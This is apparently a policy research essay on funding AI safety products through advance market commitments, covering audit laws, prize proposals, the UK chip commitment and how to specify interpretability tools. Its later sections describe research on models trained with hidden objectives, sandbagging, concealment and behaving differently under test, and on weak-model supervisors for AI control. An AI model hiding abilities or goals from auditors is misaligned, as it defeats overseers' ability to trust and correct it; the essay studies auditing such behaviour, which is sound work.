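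Governments have a better claim to act for the outsiders who might be harmed. They also have money at stake because, Trout argues, no government can credibly promise to withhold help after a disaster, though he adds that this motive disappears if the catastrophe is too large for the government to pay for. But governments also want their AI industries to grow, and they disagree with each other. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The administration promised its own voluntary assessment scheme in a June executive order, but MLex (2026) reports that it faces criticism for keeping the details private. Suppliers can't invest to meet a test they haven't seen, so a government that prefers to keep its tests confidential would be a poor sponsor for an AMC.

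Insurers want to know which AI systems are likely to cause claims. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) compares AI insurance with cyber insurance, where insurers charge more to companies with weak security or refuse to cover them. An insurer that did the same for AI would give its customers a reason to buy audits and monitoring. But insurers find it hard to judge systems whose workings they can't see, and many businesses rely on the same few models, so one flaw could lead to claims from many of them at once. An insurer can also protect itself by excluding AI from its policies, which doesn't make anyone safer. And if it paid for a safety method that anyone could use, it would reduce its competitors' claims as much as its own.

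For a philanthropic foundation, free copying is an advantage, because a method does more good if everyone can use it. A supplier that hopes to support itself through sales wants to limit copying, so the two could easily disagree about whether the code should be public. Foundations have so far shown their interest partly through lobbying. Omidyar Network (2026), which makes both grants and investments, wrote to a California legislator in June to support two bills on AI auditing. A letter costs much less than a purchase fund, and even the Gates Foundation supplied only a small part of the pneumococcal vaccine fund.

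Some of the market for safety products seems to exist already. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Didech, an Illinois legislator, as saying that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms can already perform the audits. He was defending the audit requirement, and he was describing what the firms could do, not what they had sold. Moreira Tomei and colleagues mention several commercial AI insurance ventures and cite a forecast that demand for reducing AI risk will be worth $276 billion by 2030. They also report that AI companies have offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to keep up sales. Business customers evidently worry about AI risk, but an indemnity pays them after an accident rather than preventing it.

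If Didech is right, audits are a technologically close target, and an ordinary contract may be enough to buy them. An AMC would then spend much of its money on audits that developers would have bought anyway. His remark doesn't extend to interpretability, because an accounting firm's ability to check a developer's procedures is no evidence that the developer would pay for a tool to inspect its model's internals.

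### What would be left when the fund runs out?

Gavi was a lasting customer for pneumococcal vaccine, and Frontier is looking to governments to fill that role for carbon removal. For AI safety, the firmest source of lasting demand so far is the Illinois law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, every large frontier developer must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance with the law each year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York, the other two states with laws of this kind, requires an independent audit.

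A developer could pass the Illinois audit without buying any new safety product. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, and the auditor reports on whether it has substantially complied with the framework. Some developers may still buy secured computing or monitoring to make their frameworks convincing, because the framework has to describe how the developer protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles models that evade oversight.

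The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest companies the law covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. Bad publicity would probably hurt more. Auditors would also have few customers. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year (both numbers are guesses), auditors would take in a total of $20 million a year, which might support a few specialist firms but would not justify a large investment in new methods.

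Federal law could shrink or enlarge this market. The engrossed text lets developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires independent audits that are at least as strict, so demand for audits would continue. That demand might disappear if Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them.

A California law regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any company to have an audit. Under the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with state AI requirements without registering. The law may still make audits more trustworthy, because auditors must disclose what they couldn't examine and may not assess systems they helped to build. The second rule would matter to a purchase fund, since a company that sold a developer a monitoring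 system could not then audit that system. A companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, but the California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more of the industry but is not binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company could fire its auditor without breaking the law, so a supplier would be relying on goodwill.

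OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both California laws, but according to MLex they are pressing Congress to set national standards for audits. A national audit requirement would give auditors a more secure market than one state can. It would do much less for a company selling interpretability tools unless the standards required auditors to inspect the models' internals. Somebody would then have to define an adequate inspection.

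## Who has proposed buying AI safety this way, and has any government tried it for AI?

The UK government has promised to buy AI chips that are still in development, and it calls this an advance market commitment (AMC). No government, company or foundation appears to have funded an AMC for an AI safety product. Several people have suggested one, mostly in a sentence or two. The only proposal with a detailed design is closer to a series of prizes than to an AMC.

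### Prizes for safer models

In December 2024 three researchers at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, proposed that the EU pay AI developers for making their models safer. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) argues that developers collect much of the gain from more capable models but bear only a fraction of the cost when safety fails. The EU already bans some uses of AI and makes developers liable for some damage. It also subsidises AI, but the programmes the paper covers fund things like computing power, data and adoption rather than safety.

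Under their scheme, the EU would publish a series of safety milestones for AI models, each with a payment attached. The first developer to reach a milestone would collect the payment and give the EU access to the model. Everyone else could then try for the next milestone, which would pay more. Any company or university could enter, though the EU might restrict entry to European institutions or require winners to publish their models. A board of experts would advise on the milestones, tests and payments.

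Their example of a safety measure is how often a model gets facts right when the user has explicitly asked for accuracy. This is an odd choice for a scheme meant to address neglected harm to outsiders, because customers already want accurate answers and will pay for them. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would fit the argument better.

The idea of milestones comes from how AI companies raised money. Models improved fairly predictably as developers added data and computing power, so investors could see what another billion dollars was likely to buy. The ZEW researchers hope that payments for safety will lead developers to a similarly predictable way of making models safer. Nobody knows whether one exists, and if it doesn't, the board will have trouble setting milestones that are neither trivial nor out of reach.

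The EU would measure safety by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave and others check whether they succeeded. Rehse and Valet prefer this to a fixed test because developers can train a model to pass one. If the test looks for forbidden words, for example, the model can learn to give the same dangerous advice in different words. Developers would find it harder to prepare a model for testers who use a variety of methods.

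A model that refuses every request would pass any amount of red teaming. The scheme therefore also requires good performance, measured by public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers can train a model to write answers that voters like, so Rehse and Valet's description of this measure as "pretty robust" seems generous. But it should work well enough as a check against useless models, because a model that refuses everything will lose the vote.

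The proposal cites the pneumococcal commitment as a precedent but pays developers differently. The winner's payment doesn't depend on how many people use the model, there is no market test, and the winner makes no promise about later prices. The runner-up earns nothing. If two developers each spend €30 million pursuing a €50 million reward and one finishes a week earlier, the first makes €20 million and the second loses €30 million. Under the pneumococcal commitment, GSK and Pfizer could both sell vaccine.

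A prize may still suit AI safety because safety methods are so easy to copy. Everyone benefits if the winner has to publish the method, but the proposal makes publication optional.

### Asking developers how much they need

Gavi's advisers struggled to find out what a dose of vaccine cost to make. The EU would have the same difficulty with a safer model, and the ZEW researchers suggest asking the developers. They would use choice matching, a survey method that Jakša Cvitanić and colleagues published in 2019 to encourage truthful answers. It would work as follows:

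1. The EU announces that it intends to commit substantial funding.
2. Developers who want to compete register. Only registered developers can win the next reward.
3. The EU picks some of them at random and asks each for the smallest reward it would need to reach the milestone first.
4. It also asks how much each would pay for a batch of GPUs, the processors that developers use to train models.
5. It pairs each developer with another that named a similar reward, and offers it GPUs at the price the other said it would pay. Ideally, the developer has to buy them.
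6. It looks at the range of answers and sets a reward that will attract enough competitors and fit the budget.

Once somebody has won, the EU can repeat the survey for the next milestone.

The fifth step should encourage developers to answer honestly. A developer with an expensive research plan probably needs a large reward and would also pay a lot for GPUs. If a developer with a cheap plan exaggerates, the EU pairs it with one of these developers, and the one that exaggerated has to buy GPUs for more than it thinks they are worth.

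But this rule only discourages exaggeration. Rehse and Valet write that "the opposite holds" for a developer that names too small a reward. Such a developer gets cheap GPUs, so it has a reason to understate. The EU could fix this with a small change: draw the GPU price at random and make the developer buy whenever its partner would have been willing to pay that price.

Suppose a developer really needs €20 million and values the GPUs at €1 million, and the random price can be anywhere from zero to €2 million. With these invented numbers, the two rules compare as follows.

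| Reward the developer names | What its partner would pay for the GPUs | Gain if it buys at the partner's price | Average gain with a random price |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.4 million | €600,000 | €160,000 |
| €20 million (the truth) | €1 million | €0 | €250,000 |
| €40 million | €1.6 million | –€600,000 | €160,000 |

The developer does best by telling the truth when the price is random. If it exaggerates, it sometimes has to pay more than €1 million. If it names too small a reward, it misses GPUs it could have bought for less than they are worth to it.

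Even then, the penalty for lying is small next to the prize. Exaggerating costs this developer €90,000 on average. If its answer raised the reward by €2 million and it had a one in ten chance of winning, it would gain €200,000 on average. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so each answer would affect the reward far more than in a survey of hundreds of firms, and the companies could easily agree on what to say. The ZEW researchers acknowledge that respondents might collude or misunderstand the survey. They think rough estimates are good enough and would set rewards too high rather than too low. Kremer and colleagues defended the price of the pneumococcal vaccine similarly.

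### Topping up the price of safety tools

An online essay from 2026 comes closer to Gavi's design. It starts from the premise that Anthropic may soon sell shares to the public, which could leave its founders and staff with more money to give away than the few people who assess AI safety grants can handle. The essay suggests using part of that money for an AMC. If a supplier built a tool that met a specification, donors would top up the price whenever qualifying AI laboratories used it, up to a fixed total. The essay's candidates are interpretability tools, systems for outside audits, and secure computing clusters.

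The proposal doesn't say what the specifications would contain, how large the top-up would be, which laboratories would qualify, or what a supplier could charge once the money ran out. The author admits having little experience managing funds.

The size of the top-up matters most, because it determines how much the donors can learn from a laboratory's purchase. Suppose a licence costs $1 million. If donors pay $500,000, a laboratory will buy only if it values the tool at $500,000 or more. If they pay $950,000, it might buy the tool just for publicity. The donors would also have a conflict of interest if their wealth came from Anthropic and Anthropic were a qualifying laboratory, because they would be subsidising a company in which they might still own shares.

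Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD in *AI safety prizes* (2026), thinks prizes work best when it is hard to predict who will succeed but easy to verify that someone has. His favourite candidate for a prize is therefore technology for verifying how people use computing power. He suggests an AMC for a set number of devices that would restrict a data centre to inference, meaning it could run existing AI models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for converting data centres in this way.

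Such a device suits an AMC better than most safety products. Each one costs money to make, and engineers can test it by trying to train a model on the restricted hardware. But data centre owners have no commercial reason to install the devices, so unless a law or treaty required them, the donors would be buying a stockpile. That might still be worth the money, since governments may be more willing to agree on limits if the means of enforcing them already exist.

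OscarD doubts that anyone can write a detailed specification for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A panel of experts could choose the winner instead, but that takes up their time, and entrants may work on whatever they expect the panel to like. He puts AI control, which means limiting the damage a misaligned model can do, somewhere in between. A funder could ask for a supervisor, built from a weak model, that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a stated minimum reliability and within a stated computing budget.

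OscarD also sees a financial advantage in paying late, because donors can keep their money invested until somebody succeeds. He thinks this could easily more than double its value. For a supplier this is a risk, since the investments could also collapse before it has anything to sell. OscarD does recommend that a prize come from a reputable fund with very little risk of bankruptcy. Gavi's suppliers had the World Bank's credit behind the donors' pledges, and a fund that held mostly shares in AI companies would offer much less security.

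Small research groups may be unable to wait for payment. OscarD proposes combining prizes with grants, and paying for partial results if the winners share what they found. Frontier's prepurchases similarly pay young carbon removal companies before they deliver.

### Using the government's own purchases

American proposals have focused more on what the government already buys. In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, suggests that federal agencies act as "buyer of first resort" for interpretability tools, meaning that they would be the first customers. The memo doesn't say how much they should spend or what specification the tools should meet. It mentions AMCs only in lists of funding methods, alongside grants, prizes and tax credits.

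The memo explains in more detail its plan for ordinary procurement, in which agencies that buy AI for high-stakes work would treat a system's opacity as a cost when comparing bids. Suppose one company offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency adds $2 million to the first bid for the risk of not understanding the system, the second company wins.

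This would reward interpretability without a separate fund, and AI companies might invest in interpretability to win contracts. But the agency has to determine which system is more interpretable, and somebody has to justify the $2 million. FAS concedes that a ranking is "currently challenging" and that standard measures may be premature. Until agencies have such measures, the company with the most persuasive presentation could win the advantage.

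Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, makes a broader case for rewarding safety in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026). Because American politicians are reluctant to restrict AI companies, he looks for incentives that companies might welcome. One is an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies with good safety records priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances and access to government data. He compares it to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that used federal purchasing power to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. But priority in procurement doesn't guarantee a sale, so a supplier couldn't borrow against it.

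Another of his proposals, which works more like a top-up, would give customers who bought certified AI services a tax credit of, for example, 10% of what they paid. They would still pay the other 90%, so useless services would earn very little. That is a much stronger market test than the 20 cents the poorest countries paid for a dose of vaccine. But the test wouldn't cover safety, because a company that buys a chatbot can tell whether it answers questions well but not whether it would resist a determined attacker. Safety would therefore depend entirely on the certificate.

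Arbel wants the certificate to cover resistance to attack, interpretability and resistance to deceptive behaviour by the model. He accepts that nobody has a complete set of criteria yet, so he proposes starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. This is sensible for a tax credit on services that already exist, but it would be a serious problem for a supplier that needs three years to develop a product, because the requirements could change several times before it had anything to sell. WHO ruled out stricter requirements for the pneumococcal vaccine for this reason.

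He also points out that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A fund that paid for higher scores could therefore pay companies for the more capable models they were going to build anyway.

### Britain's promise to buy chips

In November 2025 the UK government announced what it called an AMC for AI hardware. The technology secretary promised to act as a "first customer" and spend up to £100 million on high-performance AI chips for public supercomputers, according to a letter published by UK Parliament (2025). The government would buy the chips only "once they reach a high performance benchmark", according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), and the whole promise was "subject to due diligence".

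The government wanted to help British start-ups that it believed struggled to get started without investment. By June 2026 it had raised the sum to £150 million and narrowed the purchase to inference chips, which run AI models after training. The money is part of the £750 million budget for a new supercomputer, according to the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT planned to award the £150 million "this summer" and to spend another £250 million on specialised hardware later.

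It is unclear exactly who can compete. The original announcement mentioned UK start-ups, but Raconteur's *UK AI funding* notes that the June plan doesn't require the chips to come from British companies, which the government described only as "well placed to compete".

The benchmark is even less clear. The plan doesn't specify how fast a chip must be, how much electricity it may use, what test it must pass or what the government would pay for it. DSIT may have told bidders more in private, but without a public benchmark, new companies can't plan around the commitment. Frontier's pledge has the same weakness.

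When DSIT updated its *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice seeking a site for the supercomputer, on 29 July, it still described the commitment as "upcoming". It repeated that the award would come in the summer and said the first chips should go into service in early 2028. As of early December 2026, DSIT does not appear to have announced a winner or published a tender for the commitment.

The government did award two AI contracts on 2 December, but under a different scheme, a £180 million programme that pays companies to develop technology for particular public needs. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* names the winners as Arondite, which will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and Doubleword, which will try to make the government's AI computing cheaper.

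Some of the likely bidders for the chip money may no longer need it. DSIT's plan lists Fractile and OLIX among the leading British firms, and neither has delivered a chip. OLIX expects to finish its first design by the end of 2026 and deliver systems in 2027, according to FrenchWeb's *OLIX, FRACTILE, ETCHED*, and has just raised $312 million from investors. Fractile also expects its first deliveries in 2027. It has already agreed to supply Anthropic with about $250 million of chips, according to CzechCrunch's *Místo mozků pro roboty tvoří rychlé čipy pro AI*. That deal alone is larger than the UK's commitment to all firms, which is worth about $200 million.

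Despite these deals, the commitment may have encouraged investors, and it could still matter to smaller firms that have no large customer. But private companies badly want faster and cheaper inference, so even if the British scheme succeeds, it will provide little evidence about whether an AMC can create a supply of products that few customers would buy on their own.

### Why chips are easier to specify than safety

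An engineer can test an inference chip by running a known model on it and measuring how many words it produces each second and how much power it uses. A hypothetical buyer could set a clear requirement, such as twice the speed of a named Nvidia chip at half the energy per word. The existing chip provides a standard of comparison, as Wyeth's vaccine did for pneumococcus.

A supplier could still cheat a little by making its chip round numbers more coarsely, which speeds it up but can make the model's answers worse. The buyer can catch this by running the same questions on the existing chip and comparing the answers. Britain's research agency ARIA has also put £50 million into a Scaling Inference Lab where such tests can be done, and DSIT is adding at least £20 million so that more companies can try their hardware on realistic work. The government is buying the chips for its own supercomputer,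 so the researchers who use it will notice if the chips are slow.

Safety is harder to test because the buyer wants to know that something won't happen. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. A tester who tries 1,000 such requests has a 37% chance of seeing no failure (0.999 to the power of 1,000). To cut that chance to 5%, she needs about 3,000 requests. Even then, she has learned only about requests like the ones she tried, and an attacker will look for different ones. A model may also behave better when it detects a test.

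The buyer already has what it wanted when a chip runs the researchers' own work quickly, but a passed safety test is only some evidence of how a model will behave later, and the buyer has to decide how much that evidence is worth.

For now, the British government mostly pays for AI safety work in more conventional ways. A notice on Find a Tender (2026) describes a planned Centre for AI Measurement, which would help create tests for AI systems and support companies that develop products for checking them. An earlier notice, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*, describes a plan for the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to set up a standing agreement for buying research services from several suppliers. The centre might produce tests that a purchase commitment could use, but neither notice commits the government to buying a safety product that hasn't been invented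 yet.

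## Could a buyer specify an interpretability tool in advance?

A buyer could specify an interpretability tool today, because researchers already run tests that would serve as a specification. They plant a flaw in a model and see whether an auditor with the tool can find it. But tools that find planted flaws have so far been much less help in explaining behaviour that nobody planted.

### What the tools do

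A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute its answer. Anyone with the model's files can record the activations, but a person can't understand them just by reading them.

The simplest tool for interpreting a model's activations is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from, for example, harmful and harmless requests, then fit a weighted sum of the activation values that separates the two groups. This works only for things the researchers already have labelled examples of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It breaks each activation down into a few "features" from a large dictionary it has learned, and someone then has to work out what each feature stands for.

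Newer tools produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic developed the autoencoder method partly because older tools "don't speak for themselves" (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

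An AI developer might want an interpretability tool to find a hidden flaw in a model, to predict what the model will do, or to help decide whether to release it, and each purpose needs a different test.

| What the buyer wants | What a test could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden flaw | How often an auditor with the tool names the flaw, and how often he accuses a sound model | Somebody has to know which models are flawed |
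| Predict behaviour | How often the auditor correctly predicts what happens when the prompt changes | Running the new prompt is usually easier than predicting the result |
| Decide whether to release a model | Whether releases approved with the tool go wrong less often | Releases are few, and serious failures may take years to appear |

A tool can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for another. A probe that detects harmful requests is valuable for monitoring, but it doesn't explain why the model answers some of them. Most existing tests measure how well a tool finds flaws or predicts behaviour, and the third purpose has no test that a supplier could take before the contract ended.

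### Marking without an answer key

Interpretability has no equivalent of the trials that let WHO's experts accept a blood test as evidence that a pneumococcal vaccine works. Nobody knows the true explanation of a large model's behaviour, so nobody can check whether a tool's explanation is right.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) grade predictions instead. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a script containing a function that picks a random number. The model said the function returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". So the names mattered, and an explanation that mentions them predicts the change. But several accounts of the model's internal computation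 would predict the same change, and Karvonen and colleagues don't treat even their own explanations as ground truth.

SAEs have the same problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that there is no list of a model's "true" features to compare an SAE's features with, and they doubt whether one could exist.

Descriptions in plain English are easier to read but not always easier to check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that their tool sometimes invents details. For example, it may claim that a passage about a dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't, an error a reader can catch by looking at the passage. But the tool may also report that the model suspects it is being tested when the model has written nothing of the kind. The researchers could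 check these reports only indirectly. They found more of them in tests than in real use, and fewer after making the tests more realistic. This is decent evidence that the tool detects something real, but it can't show whether any single report is correct.

### Planting the flaw

Researchers can create an answer key by training a flaw into a model. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals.

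In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, which was to give answers that its reward model, the automated scorer used in training, would rate highly. They also trained the model to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who investigated without knowing the objective found it, using methods that included SAEs. The result shows that such an audit can succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often it would, or how much the SAEs contributed. The game also included no sound models, so it couldn't test whether the teams would wrongly accuse one.

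*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested whether auditors could identify models that were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their true abilities in tests. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three with odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours, a second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled the three harmless models as sandbaggers. The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, which often reveals hidden ability. They ended with two correct classifications, slightly fewer than guessing would have produced on average.

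Probes for deception picked out one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to the harmless habits, so the auditors didn't know when to trust them. The preparing team was trying to fool the auditors, which makes this a harder test than most accidental flaws would be. As Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, ten models (including five from a practice round) are too few for reliable error rates.

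AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end of each audit it could name ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It audited every model 16 times with each tool.

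| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that wrote varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second AI that got the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A second AI that wrote the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

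None of the three best tools looks inside the model. The honesty tool did harm because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

### Do the tools beat asking?

An auditor who uses an interpretability tool to find a flaw in a model might have found it just as easily by asking the model questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a benchmark to separate the tool's contribution from that of questioning. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models were trained to explain their rule honestly, a third were trained to give a false explanation, and a third were not trained to explain it. The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and then predicted others.

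Asking the models to explain themselves worked at least as well as any tool when they answered honestly. When they didn't, the best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools estimate how much the answer would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision in a new case X, D the decisions the auditor has already seen, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

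√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If a model explains itself fully and honestly, I is close to zero, and even a perfect tool would add almost nothing. A buyer therefore has to test tools on models that conceal something, and compare each result with what the same auditor can do without the tool.

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a comparison of this kind for SAEs. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks absent from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did this almost perfectly. A detector using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new tricks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give SAE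 research a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar result. SAEs sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods didn't consistently improve performance. Neither group ruled out other uses. Smith and colleagues found SAEs helpful for spotting faults in their own data, such as formatting differences that let a detector score well without detecting what it was meant to, although they thought simpler methods might have found these faults too.

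In AuditBench, SAEs helped little overall but made a large difference in one case. Some models had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent with only chat found in 1 of 16 attempts. With SAEs it found the bias in 8, because the features led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the tools that only prompt the model each raised the count to 15.

SAEs also show why a specification should name a result rather than a method. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. A buyer who asked for a better SAE in 2024 could easily have got one, but it might not have found any more flaws.

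### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by giving a finished model extra training on a narrow set of examples. This can leave traces that a real flaw wouldn't. For example, Karvonen and colleagues describe a model trained to keep a word secret. An auditor can find the word by looking for a concept that is active inside the model but unrelated to the conversation.

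How easily a tool finds a flaw also depends on the method used to plant it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in very small models. They adjusted the training so that, for each quirk, nearly all the models showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed from quirk to quirk. When a model learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of a model that already had it, activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The percentages may not hold for large models, but a supplier's score would depend on how the test's builders planted the flaws.

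Planting a flaw in a model can also make the flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that the training had damaged them. The models were worse at ordinary conversation, and their reasoning was easy to tell from the original model's. The researchers retrained them with a gentler method. The logit lens, a simple tool that shows which words a model is closest to producing partway through its computation, improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. Some of Pando's disappointing results may therefore come from damaged models rather than bad tools. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a test model shows the flaw, keeps its general abilities and otherwise behaves like the original.

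The best evidence on unplanted behaviour comes from Karvonen and colleagues. They searched real user conversations for surprising answers, changed the prompts and recorded which changes affected the answers. An AI agent then had to predict these outcomes, either from the conversation alone or with the help of SAEs, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and after another AI spent a night looking for better settings. The researchers had helped to build two of the three tools, so they were unlikely to be hoping for this result.

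The tools usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. When a prompt change did alter the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor looking for a planted flaw can search for something that doesn't belong in the conversation, but in these cases the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, listed among many others.

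This test measured prediction of behaviour that anyone could investigate by editing the prompt. Developers mostly want interpretability for questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model internally represents a prompt as a likely test without saying so in its output. The tools may do better on those questions, but it would be strange to trust them more where nobody can check their answers.

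Anthropic has one good example of a tool helping with a flaw that nobody had planted. An early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tool's descriptions showed the model fixating on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look at the training data, where they found translated questions paired with untranslated answers, which confirmed the cause. However, Karvonen and colleagues later found that an AI model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, both in this case and in three other published examples. The tool may still have saved Anthropic some searching, since a guess is only one of many things to check.

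### A sample specification

Suppose a buyer decides to pay for finding hidden flaws. The thresholds below are invented, but the terms are meant to address problems that these tests have exposed.

| Term | Sample requirement |
|---|---|
| Access | The model's files and activations, but not its training data or an unaltered copy of the model |
| Test models | 60 with a planted flaw and 60 sound ones with odd but harmless habits, all unpublished and built by several methods |
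| Flaws found | At least 50%, with one guess per model |
| False alarms | On no more than 10% of sound models |
| Margin | At least 20 percentage points more flaws found than by an equally skilled auditor with the same budget and no tool |
| Cost | No more than $5,000 per audit, including labour |

Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing each model with its original, but many real frontier models have no natural counterpart. The supplier therefore doesn't get an unaltered copy of the model.

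The limit of one guess matters now that AuditBench is public. Without the limit, an auditor who had read its list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time (10 ÷ 14), a higher success rate than any tool in the study achieved.

The false-alarm limit is barely strict enough. If 5 of every 100 real models have a serious flaw, a tool that just meets the specification will find 2.5 of them and wrongly flag 9.5 of the 95 sound ones, so only about one in five of its alarms will be correct.

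The margin has to be large because 60 models is a small sample. If an auditor's true success rate is 50%, luck typically moves the score by six or seven points, so a gain like Pando's 3 to 5 points would be hard to detect. On AuditBench as a whole, no tool that looks inside the model reached 20 points.

The cost limit is roughly what the British sandbagging audit would have cost. Its first phase took 32 hours per model, or $4,800 at an assumed $150 an hour.

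### Two ways to pass with a useless tool

A supplier could build a tool that detects the extra training used to plant a flaw. The supplier would buy or train hundreds of models with planted flaws, learn what traces each training method leaves, and design software that identifies the subject of the extra training from those traces. The harmless habits would cause few false alarms, because an auditor could dismiss a subject like "submarines" and investigate one like "flatter the user". The tool could meet the whole specification and still miss a flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training.

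Using several methods to plant flaws makes this harder, especially if some test models learn their flaws by imitation. But the supplier can study every published method, and if the buyer keeps the methods secret, honest suppliers won't know what to aim for either.

The supplier could also pass by selling a checklist. People who build test models tend to choose flaws they have read about, such as flattery, secret loyalties and cheating on programming tasks. Suppose 48 of the 60 flaws are familiar in this way. The supplier's software displays charts of activations, then prompts the auditor to ask about each familiar flaw. The auditor finds 36 of the 48 and none of the other 12, for a score of 60%. An auditor without the checklist finds 20, or 33%. The supplier passes by 27 points, though the charts contributed nothing and the buyer could have compiled the list for free.

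The buyer can prevent this trick by giving the other auditor the same checklist and the best prompting tools from AuditBench. But the buyer can supply only the aids it knows about, and the supplier has a strong incentive to find new ones. The multitask problem is acute here because any money the supplier spends on getting better at finding planted flaws is unavailable for finding real ones.

A better remedy would be to include some real flaws whose causes somebody has already confirmed. Developers could keep early versions of their models, like the one that slipped into Russian, and release them to the testers after fixing the fault. There may not be many such cases, though, and developers would have to admit to embarrassing mistakes and hand over valuable models. The collection would also lean towards flaws that people could explain without the new tool.

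### What the test leaves out

Even with these additions, the test can contain only flaws that somebody has thought of or already found, while a developer would most like to learn about flaws nobody has anticipated or found. The developer also wants to know how to interpret a clean result. A tool that catches half of planted flaws might catch half of real ones or hardly any, so finding nothing is very weak evidence that the model is safe to release.

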